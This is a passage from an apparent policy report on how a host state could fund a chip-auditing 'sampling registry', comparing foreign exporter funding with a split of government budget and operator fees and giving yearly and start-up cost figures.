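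Exporting states could fund the registry at little expense to themselves. The sampling registry's yearly cost is about 1.4% of the increase that Kessler requested for BIS enforcement in 2027. Foreign money would protect the registry from both its own government and the operators. But a foreign government could threaten to withdraw its funding during an unrelated trade dispute, and operators might see the auditors as that government's agents. If one country supplies nearly all the chips, the host state can't easily balance that country's influence with money from another exporter.

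The reference state would probably do best to split the yearly cost between its budget and operator fees. The government would pay $1.3 million for management, office staff and IT, and operators would pay $1.29 million for auditors, engineers, equipment and contracted audits. The fees would come to about $3,200 per megawatt a year, or $16,000 for a small site and $194,000 for a large one.

The registry should also be allowed to keep a reserve in case a large site closes. The British regulator can't build one up because it is allowed to recover only its costs. Exporting states could help with the $3.39 million in start-up costs and pay for their own observers. None of the registry's salaries would then depend on foreign money that could be withdrawn if relations got worse.
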